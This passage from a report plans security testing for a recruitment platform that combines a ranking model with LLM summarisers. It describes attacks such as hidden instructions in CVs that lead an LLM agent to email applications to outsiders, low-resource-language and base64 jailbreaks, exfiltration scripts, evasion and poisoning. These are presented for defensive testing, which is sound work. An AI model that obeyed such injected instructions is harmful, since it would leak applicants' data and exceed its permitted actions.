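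Defences for LLMs also lack the mathematical guarantees that researchers can give for some classifiers. Those guarantees hold only for limited changes to the input, such as 8/255 per pixel, and have not made classifiers secure in general. Rando and colleagues describe even the simplified image problem as largely unsolved.

The premise holds better for models than for complete systems. The company may never be able to stop B's LLM from following a hidden instruction, but it can set the email software to reject outside addresses. Rando and colleagues worry that layers of protection make a system too complicated and opaque to test rigorously. That concern is fair for a supplier's secret filters, but less so for a list of permitted addresses that the company can inspect and test itself.

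#### Are they harder to evaluate?

The most convincing premise is that generative AI is harder to score than predictive AI. Testers often use an LLM to judge free text, with the errors described above. If a defence filters outputs in much the same way as the judge, it can get a nearly perfect score while missing the same attacks as the judge. Checking that a defence has not made a general-purpose model less useful is also harder than remeasuring a classifier's accuracy. Suppliers may also change an LLM without announcing it, so a tester may be unable to repeat last month's result.

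Two of these problems also affect predictive models in some deployments. If the company rented its ranking model, the supplier could change it without notice. The company would also lose the training records and easy retraining that make membership inference simple to test on A.

Rando and colleagues also warn that newer models may resist ordinary attacks better without getting better at resisting the worst ones. The latest coding results only partly fit this warning. Anthropic's attacker succeeded at least once in 23 of 40 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and in 13 against Opus 5, both with reasoning switched on. The improvement therefore extends beyond the average attempt, though an attacker needs only one of the remaining 13 scenarios to succeed.

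### A common severity scale

Since the company cannot rank its percentages, it needs to compare findings by what they would allow an attacker to do. An average does not show this. CAISI's 57% average gave equal weight to success at each of five goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files, deleting them and demanding a ransom.

OWASP suggests ranking findings about agents by how much the system can do on its own, whether the effect lasts, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can undo it. With small changes, these factors also suit predictive models. The company could score each finding from 1 to 3 on each of the four factors, with 3 the worst.

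| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Wasted time, or an error that someone catches before it matters | A wrong decision about a person | Confidential data reaches an outsider, or an attacker controls a system |
| Reach | One person, once | Several people, or one person repeatedly | Most people whose data the platform holds |
| Reversibility | Staff can undo it completely | Staff can undo part of it, or only after a delay | Nobody can undo it |
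| Attacker effort | Inside access or days of expert work | Some skill, or many attempts | A few minutes with ordinary access |

Testing A showed that three edits can lift a weak applicant above the cut-off. The outcome scores 2 because the company may interview that person and overlook a better candidate. Reach scores 2 because the edits worked for 30 past applicants. Reversibility scores 2 because recruiters can correct a ranking, but the better candidate may have taken another job by then. Effort scores 3 because, although the tester used A's weights to find the edits, a candidate could make them by following ordinary CV advice.

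In B, a hidden instruction emails past applications to an outsider in one run out of 50. The outcome scores 3. Reversibility also scores 3, because nobody can recall the email. Reach scores 2, because one prompt may contain several applications. Effort scores 2, because the attacker has to write the instruction and would need about 50 uploads on average.

The company should not add the scores, because an easy attack does not make up for a minor outcome. The totals of 9 for A and 10 for B are close, although B is clearly more serious. A better rule is to fix any finding that scores 3 for both outcome and reversibility before the system goes into use, however rarely the attack works. This agrees with OWASP's warning about rare but severe results. The company would fix B first and could then decide whether A's weakness justifies a change to the model.

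The scale also reflects controls outside the model. If the email software blocked all outside addresses, B's LLM might still try to send the application in 2% of runs. The success rate measured at the LLM would stay the same, but the attack's outcome score would fall to 1 because the email would never leave the company.

The scores still depend on judgement, so two people should score each finding separately, and at least one of them should know how recruiters use the platform. If they disagree about the outcome, they may have different attacks in mind, so they should first agree on the attacker, the effort limit and the harm.

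## Building one test plan

The recruitment company can now compare its findings, but it has a limited number of days to produce them. A single plan repeats less work than one plan for component A and another for B and C if it has a common core, which the testers complete once for the whole platform, and a module of tests for each kind of model. It also needs end-to-end tests, because neither module covers an attack that passes through several components.

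### What goes in the core

Work belongs in the core if doing it separately for each kind of model would mostly give the same result, and in a module if the method depends on how the model works.

| Element | Place | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Core | A leaked application does the same harm whichever component leaks it |
| Inventory | Core | Two inventories could both omit the parser, which belongs to neither kind of model |
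| Threat model | Core | One candidate can attack A, B and C with one CV |
| Access and data-pipeline checks | Core | All three components depend on the same upload page, parser and database |
| Supplier evidence | Core | B and C have the same supplier, and the company would ask much the same questions about a rented version of A |
| Fixed versions | Core | An end-to-end result means little if one component changed during the test |
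| Harmless-use tests | Core | The same honest CVs show whether a new defence has harmed ordinary candidates |
| Reporting and retest rules | Core | Managers have to compare all the findings, and one change can affect several components |
| Attack generation | Module | A tester can calculate edits from A's weights but has to write and try out instructions for B |
| Measures | Module | Robust accuracy needs a correct label, and B's summaries have none |
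| Pass criteria | Module | A weak candidate above the cut-off does less harm than a leaked application |
| Number of repeats | Module | A always gives the same CV the same score, while B and C can vary |
| Specialist skills | Module | Searching for edits to 40 numbers takes different skills from manipulating a chatbot |

The core and the modules overlap somewhat. The tester uses the same honest CVs for every component, but checks a rank for A, a paragraph of text for B and a label for C. The pass criteria also follow one rule from the core, which is to fix severe and irreversible harm however rarely an attack works, and each module turns that rule into numbers. The company should agree on the numbers before anyone runs a test, or it may be tempted to choose ones that the platform already meets.

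Supplier evidence belongs in the core even though A has no supplier, because the company's own data scientists should be able to say what the model learned from, who can change it and who can read its inputs. The security blogger Liodeus' *AI cybersecurity review and testing* (2024) takes a similar approach to scoping. One questionnaire asks whether a client uses predictive, open or external models, then covers interfaces, third-party services and rate limits for all of them.

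### OWASP's eight steps

OWASP divides AI security testing into eight general steps. In a mixed deployment, the testers can do the first three together, then work on the attacks mostly separately, and combine their results from the sixth step onwards.

1. Define objectives and scope. The company chooses the outcomes it most wants to prevent. It also sets the minimum coverage for each component, such as the number of attack inputs.
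2. Understand the AI system. The testers make one inventory of models, data, permissions and owners, and record every version.
3. Identify potential threats. One threat model covers all three components, so the testers can see everywhere that a CV goes.
4. Develop attack scenarios. The work begins to divide here. Both testers may want to get an unsuitable candidate to interview, but one calculates edits for A while the other writes instructions for C.
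5. Test execution. Each tester runs a module with its own tools and number of repeats. They work together again on the end-to-end tests.
6. Risk assessment. Both testers score their findings on the company's severity scale and report how to reproduce them. For B and C, they also report how often each attack worked.
7. Prioritisation and risk mitigation. The company makes one list of fixes. If the parser ignored text that people cannot see, for example, it would close a route into A, B and C.
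8. Validation of fixes. The tester who found a weakness repeats the attack and tries to adapt it to the fix. The honest CVs then go through every component again.

A fix for one component can damage another, so there is good reason for the components to share part of the last step. For example, a stricter parser might remove a hidden instruction to B but also drop a genuine qualification that A counts.

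### Microsoft's experience with whole systems

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what Microsoft's AI red team learned from more than 80 operations up to October 2024. When the team began in 2018, it tested for conventional security flaws and evasion of older machine-learning models. It has therefore tested both predictive and generative models, but the paper's lessons come from its generative work.

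The team recommends starting from a possible harm and working backwards to the attacks that could cause it. On the recruitment platform, a tester who starts from "an application reaches an outsider" will examine email, web pages and the search index, while one who starts from "prompt injection" might examine only the LLM.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also advise testers to consider what a model can do. A small language model may be unable to decode instructions written in base64, a text encoding, so testing it with them would probably waste time. A larger model might decode and follow them. In Microsoft's tests of its Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following instructions, which may also make a model easier to jailbreak. An attack that the company sensibly leaves out of its test plan this year could therefore start to work when the supplier provides a better LLM.

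Several of the operations combined weaknesses. In one, the testers used prompt injections in a language with little training data to identify a system's internal Python functions. They then used an indirect injection to generate a script that ran those functions and sent out private user data. A test of the LLM alone might have shown that it followed the injected instructions, but not that this could lead to data theft.

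Another operation found a serious weakness outside the model, in a video-processing service that used generative AI. The service ran an outdated version of FFmpeg, a program that handles video files. An attacker could upload a crafted file to make the service send requests to internal systems, and potentially gain further access. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. The recruitment platform's parser also opens files from strangers, so a tester who looked only at A, B and C could miss a similar weakness.

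This is good evidence that end-to-end tests can find weaknesses that model tests miss. It is less helpful for dividing a budget, because Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report how many weaknesses each method found or how long each took.

### Which tools cover which threats

OWASP reviews open-source testing tools in two groups. The predictive AI group includes the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), Foolbox and TextAttack, and the generative AI group includes PyRIT, garak and promptfoo. The table lists the threats and data types that OWASP marks for each tool.

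| Tool | Threats | Data |
|---|---|---|
| ART | Evasion, model poisoning during development, model extraction, membership inference and model inversion | Text, images, audio, video and tables |
| Foolbox | Evasion | Text and images |
| TextAttack | Evasion, model poisoning during development | Text |
| PyRIT | Evasion, direct prompt injection | Text |
| garak | Evasion, direct prompt injection | Text |
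| promptfoo | Evasion, indirect prompt injection | Text |

All six have a tick for evasion, but no single test works for all of them. ART can search for changes to A's 40 numbers, whereas PyRIT varies the wording of a prompt.

ART is the best fit for A because it handles tables and works with scikit-learn, a common Python library for models such as logistic regression. Its documentation, Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, covers evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference. But a short script would be enough to try all eight combinations of the three CV edits. Component C needs tools from both groups. TextAttack can generate rewordings of a CV, and a generative tool can supply hidden instructions.

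None of the six has a tick for data disclosure, resource exhaustion or output that attacks other software. The company's testers would have to write some of those tests anyway, because parts of them depend on its own access rules, request limits and web pages.

#### Maintenance and ownership

OWASP's assessment dates from September 2024. It gives a 2024 count of about 4,900 stars for ART on GitHub, the code-sharing site, while Release Alert's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* shows 6,020 in 2026. Stars are a poor guide to whether a tool suits a particular system, so the company should first check the tool's latest release and known flaws.

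ART's developers still update it. NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* reports that this version removed support for MXNet, a machine-learning framework that OWASP still lists as supported, and version 1.20.1 has followed. Release Alert reports a critical flaw in versions up to 1.20.1. The component that connects ART to Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning jobs, loads model files unsafely, so a malicious file could run an attacker's code on the tester's computer. The recruitment company may not need that component, but it should still open unfamiliar model files only on an isolated machine.

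Foolbox looks less active. PyUp lists version 3.3.4, from March 2024, as the latest release. The Foolbox project page lists PyTorch 1.10.1 and TensorFlow 2.6.3, both several years old, as the versions its developers test with. TextAttack had reached version 0.3.10 by May 2024, according to its *Releases* page. The company should check for a newer version of either tool before building a test around it.

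Microsoft owns PyRIT and has released version 1.1.0, and Nvidia develops garak. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would buy the company behind promptfoo, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026). The article lists data leakage and unsafe tool use among the risks that promptfoo addresses, so OWASP's ticks may understate what it can do now. In June, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was winding down its own Evals product and recommended promptfoo instead.

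If OpenAI supplied the LLM behind B and C, using promptfoo would mean testing OpenAI's model with OpenAI's own tool. The company could still use promptfoo, which remains open source under the MIT licence according to its GitHub page, but repeating a few attacks with garak would be a precaution that takes little effort. OWASP's older review describes promptfoo's red-teaming code as proprietary, so the company should also read the licence for the version it uses.

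#### Tools for both kinds of model

OWASP lists Armory, another of the five tools in its predictive group, as covering model poisoning, evasion and direct prompt injection. It is the only one of the five listed for any kind of prompt injection, but it is not listed for indirect injection, which is the larger concern on the recruitment platform.

Tests can also share a platform, such as NIST's Dioptra, which runs and tracks experiments and saves copies of the resources they used so that others can repeat them. When NIST released it in 2024, ChannelE2E's *NIST unveils new AI model risk testing tool* described it as a way to measure evasion and poisoning attacks, as well as oracle attacks, in which an attacker learns from a model's answers. NIST (2026) also lists testing with genomic models among Dioptra's uses.

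NIST's *Dioptra* describes a plugin system that can import existing Python packages, but it doesn't mention a ready-made test for prompt injection. The company could probably run both ART and PyRIT through Dioptra, since both are Python software, but someone would have to write and maintain the connections. That seems like too much work for three components. A shared folder of test CVs and a common results table would serve much the same purpose.

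ModelAudit, part of promptfoo, could also check both kinds of model. The investment research firm Sacra reports that it scans model files in more than 42 formats for unsafe code without running the model. The recruitment company could use it only on A, because the supplier keeps the LLM's files.

Larger organisations may have more use for a common platform. In April 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy introduced Mjölnir, which tests AI models for energy operations, planning and grid management (*CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed*, 2026). The department later extended it to LLMs and agents with Stormbreaker (*CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation*, 2026), which is similar to adding a module to a common core.

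### A 20-day plan for the recruitment platform

Suppose the company has 20 tester-days and two testers, one specialising in machine learning (ML) and the other in LLMs and offensive security. A separate penetration test covers the parser, web pages and database. The pass criteria below are invented, but they reflect the severity of each harm.

| Test | Component | Common or specific | Procedure | Measure | Pass criterion | Owner | Days |
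|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and threat model | A, B, C | Common | Agree on harms and attackers; complete the inventory; check what recruiters ask B | Threats with a decision and a reason | All | Both | 1.5 |
| Versions and honest use | A, B, C | Common | Record versions; run 100 honest CVs through a test copy | Share handled correctly by each component | At most 2 percentage points below the last accepted version | Both | 1.5 |
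| Access and data pipeline | A, B, C | Common | Try to change outcomes, parameters and instructions without permission; search B's index from four accounts | Forbidden changes and search results | None | LLM tester | 1.5 |
| Supplier evidence | B, C | Common | Ask about training data, model changes, data handling and injection tests | Questions with documented answers | All | LLM tester | 0.5 |
| Evasion | A | Predictive | Try eight combinations of three edits on 200 past applications | Correctly rejected applicants who rise above the cut-off | At most 5% | ML tester | 1.5 |
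| Poisoning and altered parameters | A | Predictive | Retrain with 10, 30 and 100 invented applicants; compare the live parameters with a fresh training run | Weak CVs that rise above the cut-off; unexplained differences | None with up to 30 applicants; no differences | ML tester | 1.5 |
| Membership inference | A | Predictive | Train 200 versions on random halves of the data | True-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | At most 1% | ML tester | 1 |
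| Email and web page controls | B | Generative | Send forbidden emails and tagged text directly to the software | Forbidden actions accepted | None | LLM tester | 0.5 |
| Indirect injection | B | Generative | Upload CVs with 60 different instructions; run each five times; adapt the best | Applications sent outside; summaries with unsupported praise | No applications; praise in at most 2% of runs | LLM tester | 2.5 |
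| Direct injection and leaks | B | Generative | Ask for restricted records, the system prompt and other recruiters' inputs, in single questions and long conversations | Forbidden facts revealed | None | LLM tester | 1 |
| False facts in documents | B | Generative | Ask 20 questions five times each, before and after adding a false document | Answers that repeat the false fact | None | LLM tester | 1 |
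| Evasion and injection | C | Evasion from the predictive list, injection from the generative list | Reword 50 unsuitable CVs, add an instruction, then do both; run each version five times | CVs that ever get "meets", counted separately for each version | At most 2 of 50 | Both | 1.5 |
| From CV to interview and retraining | A, B, C | End-to-end | Put C's test CVs through A; follow B's summaries to practice interview outcomes and a retrained copy of A | CVs that pass A and C; average score of one college's graduates | At most 1 of 50; below 0.5 | Both | 2 |
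| Flood of applications | B, C | End-to-end | Set a limit of six LLM requests a minute and send 18; stop C from answering | B's share of requests; missing answers treated as "meets" | At least half the limit; none | LLM tester | 0.5 |
| Reporting and first retests | A, B, C | Common | Score the findings, report them and repeat tests after quick fixes | Severe and irreversible findings that remain | None | Both | 2 |

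The common work takes 7 days, the tests of A take 4 days, the tests of B and C take 6.5 days, and the end-to-end tests take 2.5 days. If the testers split their joint work equally, the LLM tester needs nearly 12 days and the ML tester just over 8. These figures exclude the recruiters' time for the practice interviews.

B gets the most time because it can do the most serious harm. The indirect injection test includes 300 runs before the tester adapts the attacks. Even if the attacks fail in all 300, the success rate for similar attacks could be about 1%, or about 5% if each instruction either always works or never does. The half-day test of the email controls may be the best use of time in the plan, because those controls do not depend on the LLM resisting injection. The tester should run this test first, so that the company can fix any gap before the longer injection test.

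Including the unaltered CVs, the tests of C need about 1,000 queries, which would cost only $20 at two cents each. Most of the time would go into writing the CVs and checking that no rewording has added a real qualification. The pass criterion is fairly loose, because two successes in 50 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%. The company could tighten it by testing more CVs, but a wrong "meets" is less serious than a leaked application, and a recruiter can still catch it.

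Several of the invented results from earlier tests would fail these criteria. On A, for example, the edits lifted 30 of at most 160 correctly rejected applicants, or at least 19%. The last two days cover the report and quick fixes, but retraining A with different features or changing B's permissions would need another round of tests, so the company should expect to need more than 20 days.

Two separate plans would each need much of the common work. If each repeated all seven days of it, they would take 24.5 days together and still include no end-to-end tests. A single plan would save less than this suggests, because the common work takes less time for one component than for three.

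### What the plan leaves untested

OWASP treats gaps in coverage as findings, so they belong in the report. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) accept that red teaming can be useful but argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". Listing the untested threats makes it harder for managers to mistake a finished plan for proof of security.

| Untested threat | Why the company leaves it out | What it does meanwhile |
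|---|---|---|
| Extraction of A | Algebra already shows that 41 precise scores can be enough | Assumes that any recruiter who sees scores could copy A |
| Reconstruction of A's training records | The attacker would need the exact parameters and nearly all the other records | Restricts access to the parameters |
| Poisoning of the supplier's LLM | The company has neither the training data nor the parameters | Asks for evidence and limits what B can do |
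| Gradient-based attacks on C | They would take days of work on another LLM | Tries simple rewording and instructions first |
| Recovery of text from B's search index | The attacker would first have to steal the index | Protects the index as carefully as the applications |
| CVs in languages other than English | Each language needs new attacks and someone who can judge the answers | Sends these CVs to a recruiter without using B or C |

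Microsoft's experience supports leaving out the gradient-based attacks for now. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. Gradient-based methods also take a lot of computing power and usually need full access to the model.

The language gap is more worrying. When Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, safety training in English carried over surprisingly well to the other three. The tests did not establish whether this holds for languages with less training data, and one of Microsoft's attacks used such a language. If the company receives many CVs in other languages, sending them all to a recruiter may be impractical, so tests in those languages should be the first addition to the plan.

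### When to test again

OWASP advises testing after a fix, before deployment and at regular intervals, but the components of a mixed deployment change on different schedules. When one changes, the company can use its inventory to work out which tests depend on it.

| Change | Component | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly retraining | A | Evasion, comparison of parameters, honest CVs |
| New source of applications or interview outcomes | A | Poisoning, membership inference |
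| More detailed scores, or more people who can see them | A | Membership inference; reconsider extraction |
| Supplier's model update or a new reasoning setting | B and C | All attacks on the LLM, honest CVs |
| New instructions for B | B | Injection, leaks, honest CVs |
| New instructions for C | C | Evasion, injection, honest CVs |
| New document source | B | Access to the index, false facts, indirect injection |
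| New tool or permission | B | Controls outside the LLM, indirect injection |
| New parser | A, B and C | Every test that begins with an uploaded CV |

A new document source does not require another test of C, because C looks up no documents.

The quarterly tests of A can run automatically, but they should not just repeat the old edits, because retraining changes the weights and another edit may now raise the score more. The tester should recalculate the best feasible edits and have someone check them. If the new version fails, the company can keep using the previous one while it looks for the cause, provided that version is still safe.

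The company may have no such choice with the LLM. It should ask the supplier for a fixed version and advance notice of updates. Since an update may still arrive without notice, the company could run the same 20 CVs and questions through B and C every week, several times each. If the answers changed clearly, it would run the full tests. A small change might be chance, and an unchanged result would not rule out a new weakness. The company should also know how to switch off B's email quickly, in case a test fails and the previous LLM is no longer available.

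End-to-end tests need their own triggers. If recruiters start using B's summaries more heavily, for example, A may become easier to influence even though no model has changed. The company should repeat the practice interviews when it changes how recruiters work.

### One team or two

The best argument for two specialist teams is that each can know its subject well. Someone who designs membership inference tests may know little about hijacking an agent, and both fields change quickly. A specialist is also more likely than a general tester with a standard tool to find an adaptive attack.

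But two teams may leave gaps between their areas, such as the path from B's summaries to A's retraining. They could still find an attack along that path, but someone would need the time and authority to look for it.

Published advice favours mixed skills but does not settle how to organise them. OWASP recommends both AI and offensive-security expertise for testing agents, and adds search engineering for retrieval systems. OWASP (2025) also called for data science, cybersecurity, ethics and legal teams to work together when it announced its red-teaming guide for generative AI. Microsoft's red team brings in subject experts when neither its own testers nor an LLM can judge an output reliably. On the recruitment platform, that expert would be an experienced recruiter, who can tell whether B's praise is unsupported or whether a rewritten CV would look odd.

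For a company with three components, one small team with two specialists seems a better choice than two full teams. One of the specialists should lead the plan and be responsible for the core and the end-to-end tests. A bank with dozens of models could reasonably have two teams, as long as one person was responsible for the links between them.

Neither OWASP nor Bullwinkel and colleagues compare the cost of combined and separate plans, or how many weaknesses each finds. The reasons for a combined plan are therefore that it avoids repeated work and that some known attacks cross components, not that it has a measured advantage. The recruitment company could collect its own evidence by recording how many days each weakness took to find and whether a tester with only one of the modules could have found it.
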